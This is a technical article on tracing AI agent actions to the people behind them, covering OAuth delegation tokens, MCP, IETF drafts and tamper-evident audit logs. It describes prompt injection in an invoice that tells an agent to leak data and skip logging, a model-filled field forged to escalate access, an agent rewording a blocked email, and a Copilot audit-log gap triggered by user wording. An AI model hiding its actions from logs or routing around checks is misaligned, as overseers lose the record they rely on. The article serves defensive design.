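The `tid` and `oid` claims identify Priya's account, and `azp` (authorized party) contains the agent identity's application identifier. Older Entra tokens use `appid` instead of `azp`. Microsoft also adds its own claims that mark the caller as an agent. The service therefore receives both identities, but the agent's is not in an `act` claim, so software that looks only for `act` would wrongly attribute the call to Priya alone.

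Since each agent identity has its own application identifier, `azp` can distinguish the invoice agent from the travel agent. This partly answers McGuinness's objection to relying on the client. But `azp` holds only one value. If the invoice agent calls a mail agent, which then performs its own on-behalf-of exchange, the mail system receives Priya's identity and the mail agent's, but not the invoice agent's.

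The `oid` can refer to a person, the agent itself, or an agent's own user account, so the finance service has to check which it is before it writes anything in the field for the person.

### MCP and the rule against passing tokens on

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1. An MCP server accepts only tokens issued for its own address, which the client includes in its token request. Such a token can carry Priya's identity as far as the MCP server, but MCP doesn't specify which claims should contain it or require an `act` claim. Some access tokens are random strings, so the MCP server has to query the authorization server to find out which user they represent. Jones and colleagues allow `act` in that response too.

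If the MCP server needs to call another service, it must use a separate token for that service and must not pass on the one it received. Although forwarding Priya's token would carry her identity to the finance service with no extra work, the finance service would have to accept tokens meant for other audiences. Any MCP server that Priya connected to could then use her token there. The finance log would also show calls from the MCP server as if they came from the client.

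The rule is sensible, but it leaves open whether the replacement token contains Priya's identity. A developer can comply by using a shared service account, but then her identity isn't passed beyond the MCP server. To pass it on, the MCP server can do a token exchange, using the token it received as the subject token. This is easiest when one authorization server covers both systems. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that works inside one company while the user waits, but expects problems when tasks cross companies or continue after the user has left.

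An MCP server may have even less information about the agent than about Priya. Dynamic client registration lets a program register itself with an authorization server, and South warns that open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients. In newer versions of MCP, the preferred client identifier is a web address belonging to the software's developer. An investigator can then identify the developer, but everyone who runs the same desktop agent will have the same identifier.

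### IETF proposals for longer routes

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but the IETF work that extends it is still in draft. The drafts address three routes: from one company to another, through one company's internal systems, and along a chain of several agents.

Suppose the unpaid invoices are in an outside company's billing service, which Priya signs in to through her employer's identity provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how her agent could get an access token for that service without asking her for consent again. The agent sends the proof of her sign-in to the identity provider. The identity provider checks its policy and returns a signed grant that contains Priya's identifier, the agent application's client identifier and the address of the billing company's authorization server. That server already accepts sign-ins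 from this identity provider, so it can find Priya's local account. It then applies its own rules and issues the access token.

The main benefit for logging is that the identity provider takes part and can record the connection. In the usual OAuth procedure, it can't, because the two applications connect directly. But Priya no longer approves each connection, so her identifier in the billing company's log would show that her employer's policy allowed the agent to act for her, not that she approved the connection herself. The grant also identifies the agent mainly through `client_id`. According to McGuinness, the method permits an actor token but leaves the resulting `act` claim to later specifications. McGuinness proposes such a specification, which also adds a `sub_profile` field to distinguish an AI agent from a person or an ordinary service.

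*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that accompanies a request through all the programs that handle it inside a company. The company's outermost service exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token, and each program passes the same one to the next. The token contains the identity of the user or program that started the request, the request's purpose, and details such as the original caller's IP address. Changing any of this invalidates the signature. The tokens last for minutes at most, so a stolen one is of little use.

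Scheduled tasks weaken this scheme as evidence. A program that starts a task on a timer can request a transaction token for a user who isn't there, and may support the request with a statement it signed itself. Tulshibagwale and colleagues describe this as impersonating a user chosen from information available to the program. If Priya's monthly invoice run worked this way, every internal log would contain her identifier, but only because the scheduler had put it there. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes using `act` and `sub` in these tokens to include the agent as well.

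RFC 8693 permits nested `act` claims, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it has no common rules for preserving and extending an actor chain across several token exchanges. If an authorization server drops the invoice agent from the chain when the mail agent exchanges its token, the new token is still valid.

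Prasad and colleagues would have each company decide whether to accept the authorization server's statement alone as evidence for the chain, or also require a signature from every agent that passed the work on. The company would separately decide whether each service receives the whole chain, selected parts of it, or only the current actor. These options give six profiles. Each profile keeps one workflow identifier from start to finish, so an auditor can connect the steps even if no service received the whole chain.

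Signatures from each agent are useful when one company has reason to doubt another's authorization server. Within a single company, the extra keys and stored proofs are probably too much work for a task like reading invoices, though they may be worthwhile for bank transfers. A signed chain also proves only that the agents took part, not that the mail agent sent the message Priya wanted.

The invoice example spans five separate proposals at different stages:

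| Proposal | What it adds for logging | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parecki and colleagues | The identity provider takes part in access between companies | 04, 21 May 2026 | Working group draft; expires 22 November 2026 |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | One signed user and request context for all internal calls | 11, 30 July 2026 | Working group consensus; submission to the IETF's steering group planned for December 2026 |
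| McGuinness | The same actor format in several kinds of token | 00, 30 April 2026 | Individual draft; expires 1 November 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Rules for keeping a chain across exchanges | 01, 15 June 2026 | Individual draft; expires 17 December 2026 |
| Raut | Agent context in transaction tokens | May 2026 | Individual draft; expires 23 November 2026 |

A company that starts today can rely on RFC 8693 and should treat the other formats as likely to change. Of these, transaction tokens are the furthest along. The working group hasn't endorsed the three individual drafts, which overlap enough that the IETF is unlikely to adopt all of them unchanged.

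### A contradiction in the draft on auditing agents

Developers who copy sample tokens from drafts also need to compare them with the text. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that a user who is a natural person should be the `sub` of any token for the agent's run. Their sample access token does the opposite. These are the relevant parts:

```
{
  "sub": "agent-42",
  "audit": {
    "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "agent-42"]
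  }
}
```

The agent is the subject, and the user appears only inside a new `audit` claim. The sample has no `act` claim either, although Kühlewind and Birkholz write just above it that the cryptographic delegation chain remains there. A token that followed their text would contain this instead:

```
{
  "sub": "user-123",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-42" }
}
```

The text and the sample disagree about whose authority the token represents, not just about placeholder field names. Given the sample, an existing service would treat `agent-42` as acting for itself, and its log would omit the user unless the service also supported the `audit` claim. The text is the better guide here because it agrees with RFC 8693.

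### Where the person's identity disappears

Even with a suitable token format, an agent can lose Priya's identity by requesting a new token in its own name. OAuth's client credentials grant lets software do this with only its own credential. Suppose Priya's token expires mid-task, and the developer programmed the agent to retry with any token it can get. The query succeeds without an error, but the subject is now `invoice-agent`, which may have wider access than Priya. The finance service can prevent this by rejecting tokens that don't identify a user for operations that require a user. The agent then has to stop until Priya signs in again, which is inconvenient but keeps the record accurate.

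Static API keys are harder to fix, because the receiving service has no signed user identity to check. The key identifies an account or an application, and is the same whether the agent is working for Priya or her manager. The software that holds the key could add Priya's identifier in a separate field, but the service could not verify it. A practical compromise is to keep the key in a gateway that accepts only user tokens. The gateway checks Priya's token, records her and the agent, and makes the outside call with the key. The service does not receive her verified identity, so the company needs a correlation identifier to link the gateway's record to the service's.

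Long tasks create a different problem, since tokens carrying Priya's name may stay valid after her authority has ended. Under RFC 8693, an exchange is a one-time event, and the new token has no close link to the old one. If an administrator disables Priya's account at 09:20, her agent's token may keep working until it expires at 09:24, unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. That four-minute gap may not matter much, but a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access tokens without the user, can extend it to months if nobody revokes it. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue refresh tokens for most exchanges, but allow them for work that continues after the user has left.

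For Priya's monthly invoice run, the company therefore has to store her permission separately from her login session. It should give that permission an end date and check before each run that she still works there and is still allowed to read invoices. If she has left, the run should fail until somebody else takes responsibility for it. Switching silently to the agent's own identity would let the run continue, but the log would no longer show that a person had requested it.

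A service can also receive both identities and discard one. JWT software normally ignores claims it doesn't recognize, so a service that recognizes only `sub` will accept a delegation token, apply Priya's permissions and log her as the sole actor. The log entry then looks the same as one for impersonation. McGuinness proposes that services publish whether they support the actor format, but a service that can read the claim may still not log it. The company should make a test call with a delegation token and check that the agent's identifier appears in the log entry.

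Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop can avoid token exchange. South notes that these agents bypass authorization controls designed for programs that call services directly. If the agent uses a browser where Priya has already signed in, the website receives her session cookie but no separate identity for the agent. OAuth also suits shared agents poorly, because it is designed for one user to give permission. When three colleagues direct an agent in the same chat channel, a token with Priya as its only subject may not show that another colleague requested the query.

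The weakest way to identify Priya is to let the model write her name into the tool call:

```
{
  "tool": "finance-db/run_query",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE status='unpaid'",
    "requested_by": "priya.nair@example.com"
  }
}
```

The model may have taken that address from her sign-in details, from an old message, or from text that a supplier typed into an invoice. It could also have made a mistake. If the finance service uses `requested_by` to decide which invoices the caller may read, a prompt injection that replaces Priya's address with the finance director's could give the agent access that Priya doesn't have. The log would then record the query as the director's.

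Developers can avoid this by removing the user field from the inputs the model can fill in. The host or gateway adds the identity from Priya's signed-in session after the model produces the call, and the finance service checks the token instead of the arguments. If an older tool still has a `requested_by` field, the log can keep its contents as text from the model, but the `person` field should come only from the token.

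## Where the record is written, and how it is protected from gaps and changes

A verified token settles whose name belongs in a tool-call record. Some program still has to write the record, and whoever controls that program can leave entries out or change them later. Priya's company has four places to choose from:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|---|
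| The model, through a logging tool | Its stated reason for a step | Anything it omits or gets wrong | Anyone whose text reaches the model |
| Agent runtime | The prompt, tool calls, approvals and retries | What tools and scripts do once they are running | The machine's administrator, and sometimes the user or the agent |
| Gateway | Checked identities, policy decisions, permitted and refused calls | Calls that take another route, and usually the prompt | The gateway's administrators |
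| Tool server | The request as it arrived, the account used and the result | The prompt, calls refused earlier, and calls to other tools | The server's operator |

### Why the model shouldn't keep its own log

A developer can give the model a tool called `log_action` and instruct it to use the tool before every other call. This is quick to set up, and it records the model's stated reason for a step, which isn't directly available in the other places. But the log then depends on the model to write it. In a long task, the model may skip an entry, describe a query inaccurately, or log an email that was never sent.

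Prompt injection makes this worse. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice telling the model to send out the invoice list can also tell it not to log the message. A model that follows the first instruction will probably follow the second, and the log will then lack an entry the security team needs. A missing entry is therefore no evidence that nothing happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful for monitoring, but not that it can give a third party evidence that nobody can credibly deny.

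### The agent runtime

The runtime executes the model's tool calls, so it can record them without relying on the model to report them. It also has the prompt, the approvals and the failed attempts. It mainly misses the actions of software that the agent starts. If an agent runs a script through a command-line tool, the runtime records one command, even though the script may send forty queries to the database.

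The runtime on Priya's laptop normally has her permissions, so she could edit a log file stored there, and so could the agent if it has a tool for writing files. Immediately sending each record to another machine protects the records already sent, but somebody who controls the laptop can still send false ones.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records agent actions on personal computers. PunkGo is designed for untrusted agents, which have no way to change an entry after submitting it. Its guarantees don't cover an attacker with administrator access, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole log.

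PunkGo's log can also have gaps if an agent is able to run commands without reporting them. The agent runs each command itself, then submits a report with hashes (short fingerprints) of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of those hashes, but not whether they refer to real content. In Zhang's completeness test, all 15 permitted actions appeared in the log, but the test had submitted all 15, so it didn't cover unreported commands.

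### The gateway and the tool server

A gateway can record each call before the tool server receives it, including calls the gateway refuses. A separate team often runs the gateway, which makes it harder for the agent's developers to hide their mistakes.

The gateway records only what passes through it. An MCP server on Priya's own machine can run without a network gateway, and an agent that has the database password can connect to the database directly. The company therefore has to keep the password away from the agent and have the database reject connections from anywhere except the approved server.

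Even then, the gateway doesn't observe what the tool server does next. Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu, raised this objection in a talk covered in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*. He argued that relying on the gateway alone means trusting all the traffic beyond it. He would put a policy engine in each service, with its own log of decisions. Those logs would cover what the gateway misses, but the company would have many more logs to combine.

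Traefik Labs, which sells gateways, has a product that applies rules both to the agent's tool call and to the tool's onward call to the service behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026). An investigator still needs the application's own records to find out the business result.

The tool server is closest to the action, so it can record which account it used, whether the query succeeded and how many rows came back. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request it observed instead of copying the agent's description. But an MCP server may belong to an outside developer, who could have reasons to leave out a failure.

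For most companies, the gateway is the best place for the main record, because it can verify identities and log refusals in one place. The runtime's record adds the prompt and the approvals, and the tool server's record can be used to check the other two. The model's account is worth keeping only as a comment.

### Separating checked values from claims

A record often combines values from several places, and a reader can't tell which of them anybody checked. Grouping them by origin solves this. The gateway's record of Priya's query could look like this in shortened form:

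```
{
  "recorder": "gateway-2",
  "seq": 119,
  "verified": {
    "person": { "tenant_id": "7d1e...", "object_id": "c52a..." },
    "agent": "invoice-agent",
    "policy_decision": "allow"
  },
  "reported_by_tool": { "status": "success", "rows": 37 },
  "supplied_by_agent": {
    "reason": "The finance director asked for this list",
    "requested_by": "finance.director@example.com"
  }
}
```

The gateway took the person and the agent from a signed token and made the policy decision itself. The number of rows is only what the tool server reported. The last two values came from the model, and here both are false. Storing them separately, rather than in one flat list, helps readers avoid mistaking them for checked values and lets them use the false values as a clue that somebody manipulated the agent.

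The separation has to happen when the gateway writes the record, because the hashes and signatures that protect the record afterwards would also preserve a false `requested_by` value.

### Records that exist but can't answer the question

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. A log with every database call but none of the queries would score well on a simple count of recorded actions and still be of little use.

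They also show how one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose Priya's company requires approval before an agent sends invoice data outside the company. If the log has no approval field, an auditor can't tell whether any of the messages complied, however many were logged. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. Reporting that is better than reporting "no violations found", which an automated check could easily produce from the same log.

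Logging failed attempts matters for a similar reason. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that changes an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval on the next attempt. If the log held only the final message, this would look like an ordinary send, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

PunkGo deliberately leaves actions outside an agent's permissions out of its log, because it only commits actions that pass its checks. Zhang's alternative defense is a budget that limits how many actions an agent can take. That may slow an agent down, but the security team still wouldn't know that the agent kept trying to reach the payroll files. Zhang describes logging refusals as an optional extension, and a company that uses the log for investigations should want it.

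Performance monitoring systems often keep only a sample of events to save storage. A sample is enough to measure average speed but not to establish whether Priya's agent sent a particular message. Traefik Labs says it sends audit evidence along a separate path without sampling.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot gap

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents, could summarize a file without recording the access in the audit log. The log normally showed which file Copilot had used, but when Korman asked Copilot not to link to the file in its summary, the log didn't show the access. An employee planning to take confidential documents to a competitor could have read them this way without leaving the usual evidence.

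Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which fixed it in August 2025. By his account, Microsoft rated it important but did not issue a CVE, the public identifier normally used to track a security flaw, and had no plans to notify customers. Microsoft reasoned that customers didn't have to do anything because the fix would reach them automatically.

That reasoning applies to future accesses but not to old logs. A company investigating a leak from the spring of 2025 could still treat a missing entry as evidence that an employee had not used Copilot to read a file, unless it knew about the flaw. Microsoft should therefore have told its customers.

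The user's wording changed what the log contained, even though Copilot was a commercial product with a built-in audit system. A company can test for this kind of flaw by placing a harmless file in its document store, asking the agent about it in different ways, and checking the log after each request. It should repeat the test after software updates.

### Finding missing records

Sequence numbers are a simple way to detect some missing records. The gateway gives each call the next number before forwarding it, so if the log contains 118 and 120 but not 119, a record is missing. Each copy of the gateway needs its own identifier and counter, since two copies would otherwise both produce a record 119. The gateway also needs to mark each restart in the log, or an investigator may mistake the counter's return to 1 for a deletion.

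If the last few records are missing, there is no gap in the numbers. To help detect this, the gateway can write a closing record with the total number of calls when an agent finishes. If there is no closing record, the agent may still be running, the gateway may have crashed, or somebody may have removed the end of the log. Neither the numbers nor the closing record can help detect a call that never reached the gateway, because it never received a number.

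Nian and colleagues point out that a log with no approval in it may mean that nobody approved the action, or that the software failed to record the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase could help to separate these cases, but Nian and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved.

Software can also lose a record because one field is blank. If the logging program requires a person's identifier and Priya's token is missing, the program may reject the whole entry. The program should instead write the entry with `unknown` in the person field and a reason such as `token_missing`. The security team can count these entries. If their share jumps from 0.1 percent to 8 percent after an update, the update probably broke the identity check.

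The most useful test compares the company's records with those of the systems its agents used. Suppose the database logged 412 queries from `svc-agents` on 5 October, but the gateway recorded only 409 permitted query calls. The three extra queries may have bypassed the gateway, or the gateway may have lost records. The difference may also be harmless, since one tool call sometimes causes several queries. If a permitted call has no matching query, the call may have failed before reaching the database, or the database may not log every query. The comparison cannot detect an action missing from both logs.

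The company also has to decide what happens when the log storage fails. If the gateway keeps forwarding calls, agents can continue working, but their actions go unrecorded. Blocking every call avoids that gap but can stop work across the company. It seems reasonable to block emails, payments and deletions, while allowing low-risk reads for a short time if the gateway can store their records locally.

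If the original records are gone, investigators have few options. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed about 82 to 87 percent of tokens (small pieces of text) correctly. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5 percent, although the alternatives reached at most 4.2 percent. The method might show that the mail agent drafted a message, but not that Priya requested it or that the invoice agent queried the database.

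### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A complete log is still weak evidence if somebody can change it without being noticed. One defense uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing even one character changes the value, and with a function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

In a hash chain, each value depends on the current record and on the value before it:

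```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is record number i, `h_i` is its hash, `H` is the hash function, and `||` means joining two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, `h_0`. Suppose Priya's agent obeyed the hidden instruction in the invoice, then finished the task she gave it. The log contains three records, with short invented hashes in place of real ones:

```
r_1  09:14:07  query  finance.invoices           h_1 = 3fa1
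r_2  09:14:31  send   billing@outsider.example   h_2 = 9c07
r_3  09:14:52  send   colleague@example.com      h_3 = e58b
```

An attacker who wants to hide the leak changes the recipient in `r_2` to an address inside the company. An auditor recalculates the hash from `h_1` and the changed record and gets, say, `41d6`, which doesn't match the stored `9c07`. If the attacker replaces `h_2` with `41d6`, the mismatch moves to `r_3`, because `h_3` was calculated from the old `h_2`.

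But the attacker can also recalculate `h_3`. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain that passes every internal check. The final hash changes from `e58b` to `7b20`, but only someone who kept the old value will notice.

Removing records from the end of the log is easier still. If the attacker deletes `r_2` and `r_3`, the remaining record `r_1` and its hash `h_1` are still valid and contain no sign that more records followed, so the log looks like that of an agent that ran a query and stopped.

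Both attacks fail if an auditor keeps the latest hash and the number of records somewhere the attacker can't reach. The auditor expects three records ending in `e58b`, and neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one matches. A company might send both values to a separate system every minute. An attacker could then change only records from the last minute without detection.

The recording program must always write the same record in the same form, since a different order of fields would change the hash. It must also remove passwords before hashing, because removing them later would look like tampering. Where the law may require deletion, the program can store the sensitive content separately and put only its hash in the chain.

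### Merkle trees for large logs

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check one record out of a million. Starting from a trusted final hash, the auditor has to work through every record between the one in question and the end of the chain. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by arranging the hashes in pairs:

```
L_1 = H(r_1)   L_2 = H(r_2)   L_3 = H(r_3)   L_4 = H(r_4)
N_12 = H(L_1 || L_2)          N_34 = H(L_3 || L_4)
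root = H(N_12 || N_34)
```

To prove that `r_2` is in this log, the company gives the auditor the record, `L_1` and `N_34`. The auditor hashes the record to get `L_2`, combines it with `L_1` to get `N_12`, and combines that with `N_34` to get the root. If the result matches a root the auditor already trusts, the record is in the log. The auditor doesn't need to read the other three records. In practice, the software adds one prefix when hashing records and another when hashing pairs, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate value as a record.

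This set of hashes, called an inclusion proof, contains about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log of a million records has 20 levels, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A Merkle tree also allows consistency proofs, which show that today's log begins with exactly the records that were in yesterday's. An auditor who saved yesterday's root can check such a proof without downloading the log. If somebody has since changed or deleted an old record, the company can't produce a valid proof.

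Zhang tested these proofs in PunkGo by bypassing the software after five actions and changing the third record directly in the database. The record then failed verification against the original root. Proofs for a log of 10,000 records had the expected size of 14 hashes (448 bytes), but PunkGo took about 19 milliseconds to produce each one because it loads every hash from storage before selecting the few it needs. Zhang tried to repeat the test with 100,000 records and found it impractical. Proof size would not be a problem for a log of a million records, but PunkGo's current software would need changes to handle such a log well.

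An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the log contains every tool call, so the checks for missing records are still necessary.

### What signatures, attestation and transparency logs prove

A digital signature lets an auditor check that a record is exactly what the holder of a private key signed. If the gateway signs each record, a database administrator who doesn't have the key can't forge a record. But someone who controls both the gateway's log and its key can change a record and sign it again.

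Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of a log on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 allows only additions, level 2 links the records with hashes, and level 3 adds signatures that outsiders can verify. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it has no level for keeping a hash outside the operator's control. A company could reach level 3 and still delete the latest records from its own log, because separate signatures on the remaining records would stay valid.

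Attestation provides evidence about the software that produced a record, including its configuration. For example, an auditor could verify that the gateway was running the approved version with logging switched on. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording the absence of such evidence, since that is also relevant to an audit. But attested software can still have bugs, and it can record false information received from another source.

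A transparency log accepts only additions and gives a receipt for each one. The receipt proves that a record with this content existed when it was registered, so the company can't later deny the record or claim that its content was different. Certificate Transparency, which browsers use to check the certificates that identify websites, already works this way on a very large scale.

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
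|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a key signed this exact record | That the record is true, or that no others are missing |
| Attestation | Which software produced the record, and in what configuration | That the software had no bugs or received correct information |
| Transparency log | The record existed with this content when somebody registered it | That the record is true, or that anybody registered the other actions |

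A dishonest operator could show the company one version of a transparency log and its auditor another, and each version might be consistent on its own. To catch this, at least two independent parties have to compare the roots they received. PunkGo normally has one user on one machine, so Zhang says it would need to publish its roots or send them to a trusted third party. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose, but it doesn't yet have an outside check.

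Traefik Labs uses separately administered witnesses to detect changes to logs. Help Net Security reports that its product puts fingerprints of gateway logs in a transparency log, while the original content stays in storage that the customer controls. The witnesses can show whether somebody rewrote or shortened the part of the history they had already seen, even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key. They can't restore deleted content or verify records they never received. These are the vendor's claims about a product it planned to release by the end of September 2026, not the results of an independent test.

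### What the protection costs

Protected logging appears to add little delay, based on the available measurements. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and produces signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95 percent of calls delayed by at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99 percent by at most 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, Aegis would add about 17 milliseconds to Priya's two tool calls, in a task where the language model probably takes several seconds.

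This 8.3-millisecond figure includes sending the call to Aegis, scanning it and applying the rules, but Nian and colleagues don't report the time for signing and storage separately. Aegis also records the immediate caller more reliably than the full delegation chain, so its records don't fully establish who requested an action. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis and acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case.

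In Zhang's tests, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record a read, and about 1.3 milliseconds to record an action that creates or changes something or runs a command. It handled roughly 390 to 450 actions per second on a desktop computer with a fast processor, which is plenty for one person's agents. A large company would probably need several logs in parallel, because PunkGo adds records one at a time to keep them in a single order.

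The two sets of figures are good evidence that tamper-evident logging is fast enough for ordinary agents. They don't show that PunkGo is six times faster than Aegis, because the programs do different work. Storage, key management and staff time to investigate gaps are likely to be the greater expense.

### An independent auditing service

Kühlewind and Birkholz combine these methods in one architecture. The user's application, the agent and each outside service produce their own records with a shared identifier. A separate auditing service converts the records to a standard form, signs them with its own key, and registers them with a transparency log before they leave the agent's environment. An auditor can later compare what the user asked for with what the agent and the services recorded.

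If the agent's record of Priya's task omitted the message to the outside address, the mail service's record could expose the omission. The agent couldn't prevent that by editing its own log, because it would control neither the mail service's records nor the auditing service's key.

Separate records also help when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveler who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveler's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part. Without linked records from each of them, the traveler can't show which one made the mistake, and may not know whom to ask for a refund.

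The draft also allows arrangements that are less independent. The program that runs an agent may act as its recorder, which is simpler but makes collusion easier. Agents may also keep their own audit stores and send each other copies over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the companies that run the agents. Registering records with an outside transparency log reduces the risk of later changes, but it can't supply a record that the program never created.

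Kühlewind and Birkholz's full design treats the agent as untrusted and the audit store as only partly trusted. Where a company needs protection against a compromised transparency log, they recommend registering records with several logs and checking that they agree. That may be sensible for bank transfers between companies. For reading invoices inside one company, a gateway log would give much of the benefit for far less work if another department kept the log's latest hash.

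Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their design doesn't solve:

- A dishonest service may refuse to record what happened. If the mail provider hides a message and the agent's side does the same, an auditor may have nothing to compare.
- The operators of all the parts may work together. Independent signatures offer little protection if everyone agrees to sign the same false account.
- The model may have harmful aims or make bad choices. An accurate record of the invoice leak doesn't prevent the leak.

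### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

Making this architecture a standard would take a group of companies and engineers willing to work on it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting to discuss whether a subject needs a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

AUDIT nevertheless got a session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. The agenda gave Kühlewind ten minutes to explain the architecture, followed by examples from consumer services, cloud computing, and the auditing of audio and text. It set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and proposed charter, and barred presentations of solution drafts. The main question was therefore whether the IETF should take on the work, not whether it should adopt Kühlewind and Birkholz's design.

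Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that identifiers meant to make agents traceable could also let different services combine information about the people who use them. This is a serious objection to a design that depends on a shared identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier or using a different one for each service where the services don't need to match records.

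The agenda ended with questions for the participants and a discussion of next steps, but it doesn't include their answers. Whether the IETF has agreed to form a working group remains unconfirmed.

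## Linking the tool call to the logs of the systems it touched

Even a well-protected tool-call log shows only what the agent requested and, usually, what the tool server reported back. The resource log, which the database or mail system writes itself, shows what took effect there. The tool-call log could contain `success` even if the database accepted an update and then canceled the whole transaction, or the mail service accepted a message and rejected it a few seconds later.

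The resource log also comes from a different system. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) criticizes ordinary logging because the same party writes, stores and displays the evidence about its own behavior, and a separate log partly addresses that problem. But an entry in the resource log may omit either the person or the agent, so an investigator has to work out which entries belong together.

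Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

### Matching by user and time

Suppose the gateway recorded Priya's two calls like this:

```
gateway   09:14:07.212  ev-81c2  person=c52a...  run_query  finance.invoices
gateway   09:14:52.640  ev-81c9  person=c52a...  mail/send  colleague@example.com
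```

The database and the mail system recorded these entries:

```
database  09:14:07.305  svc-agents   SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices ...
mail      09:14:53.018  priya.nair   Send  colleague@example.com
```

The email is easy to match. The investigator looks up `c52a...` in the directory, finds `priya.nair`, and sees an entry with the same recipient logged less than half a second later. The database entry doesn't name Priya, so the match depends on the shared account, the table and a gap of 93 milliseconds. Those details are enough if no other agent queried the invoices around that time.

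On a busy system, the investigator also has to choose how large a gap to allow between the timestamps in the two logs. The two machines' clocks may disagree, and one log may record when a query started while the other records when it finished. A five-second window could miss a slow query, but a two-minute window could include dozens of queries from other employees' agents.

A better window doesn't help when Priya makes two requests at once. While the agent is still working on the invoices for her colleague, she asks it to prepare a payment summary for an outside accountant. The resource logs then contain four entries:

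```
database  09:14:07  svc-agents   SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices ...
database  09:14:09  svc-agents   SELECT supplier, amount, bank_account FROM invoices ...
mail      09:14:52  priya.nair   Send  colleague@example.com
mail      09:14:55  priya.nair   Send  accountant@outside.example
```

The security team wants to know whether the agent read the suppliers' bank accounts for the colleague or for the accountant. Both queries came before both emails, and all four entries involve the same person and agent, so either query could belong with either email. The runtime may have used separate prompt identifiers for the two requests, but the database and the mail system never received them.

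### Matching by a shared identifier

The gateway can avoid this problem by creating a delegation identifier for each request and passing it on with every call. If both systems store it, the entries look like this:

```
database  09:14:07  svc-agents   del-17   SELECT supplier, amount FROM invoices ...
database  09:14:09  svc-agents   del-18   SELECT supplier, amount, bank_account FROM invoices ...
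mail      09:14:52  priya.nair   del-17   Send  colleague@example.com
mail      09:14:55  priya.nair   del-18   Send  accountant@outside.example
```

The agent read the bank accounts while working on the accountant's summary. The entries don't prove that the email contained any account numbers, so somebody would have to check the email itself.

A delegation identifier covers everything the agent does for one request, so a failed query and an identical retry share the same one. The gateway also needs to send an identifier for each call, such as `ev-81c2`, so that someone reading the logs can tell them apart.

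*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used a similar method for agents that helped with customer identity checks. At first, its logs were good enough for finding software faults, but an auditor who started with a customer's case number couldn't find the document retrievals and policy checks behind a refusal. The institution then required every MCP tool call to include the case number in a header, which let internal auditors reconstruct all the tool calls in a case from that number alone.

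This is one practitioner's account without measurements, but it gives a realistic idea of the work required, since developers had to update every tool that didn't accept the new header. A case number is also less precise than a delegation identifier. Several employees and agents may work on the same case, so the number links their work but doesn't identify who authorized each part.

### An invoice email in three Microsoft logs

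Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, demonstrates a match across real logs. In a scenario he staged for the security company Red Canary, an agent sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on behalf of his test account. He then reconstructed the event in three steps:

1. He started with the Exchange audit record, which the mail system wrote. It contained the agent's identifier, the user's address, the recipient, the subject and the time, 15:27:05 UTC on 8 May 2026. It also contained an IP address, but this belonged to Microsoft and might not have been where the request came from.
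2. He searched the activity log of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs access Microsoft 365. Two values matched the Exchange record: an identifier for the access token and an identifier for the individual request. The Graph entry showed that the agent had called the `sendMail` function, and gave the true source address and the permissions in the token.
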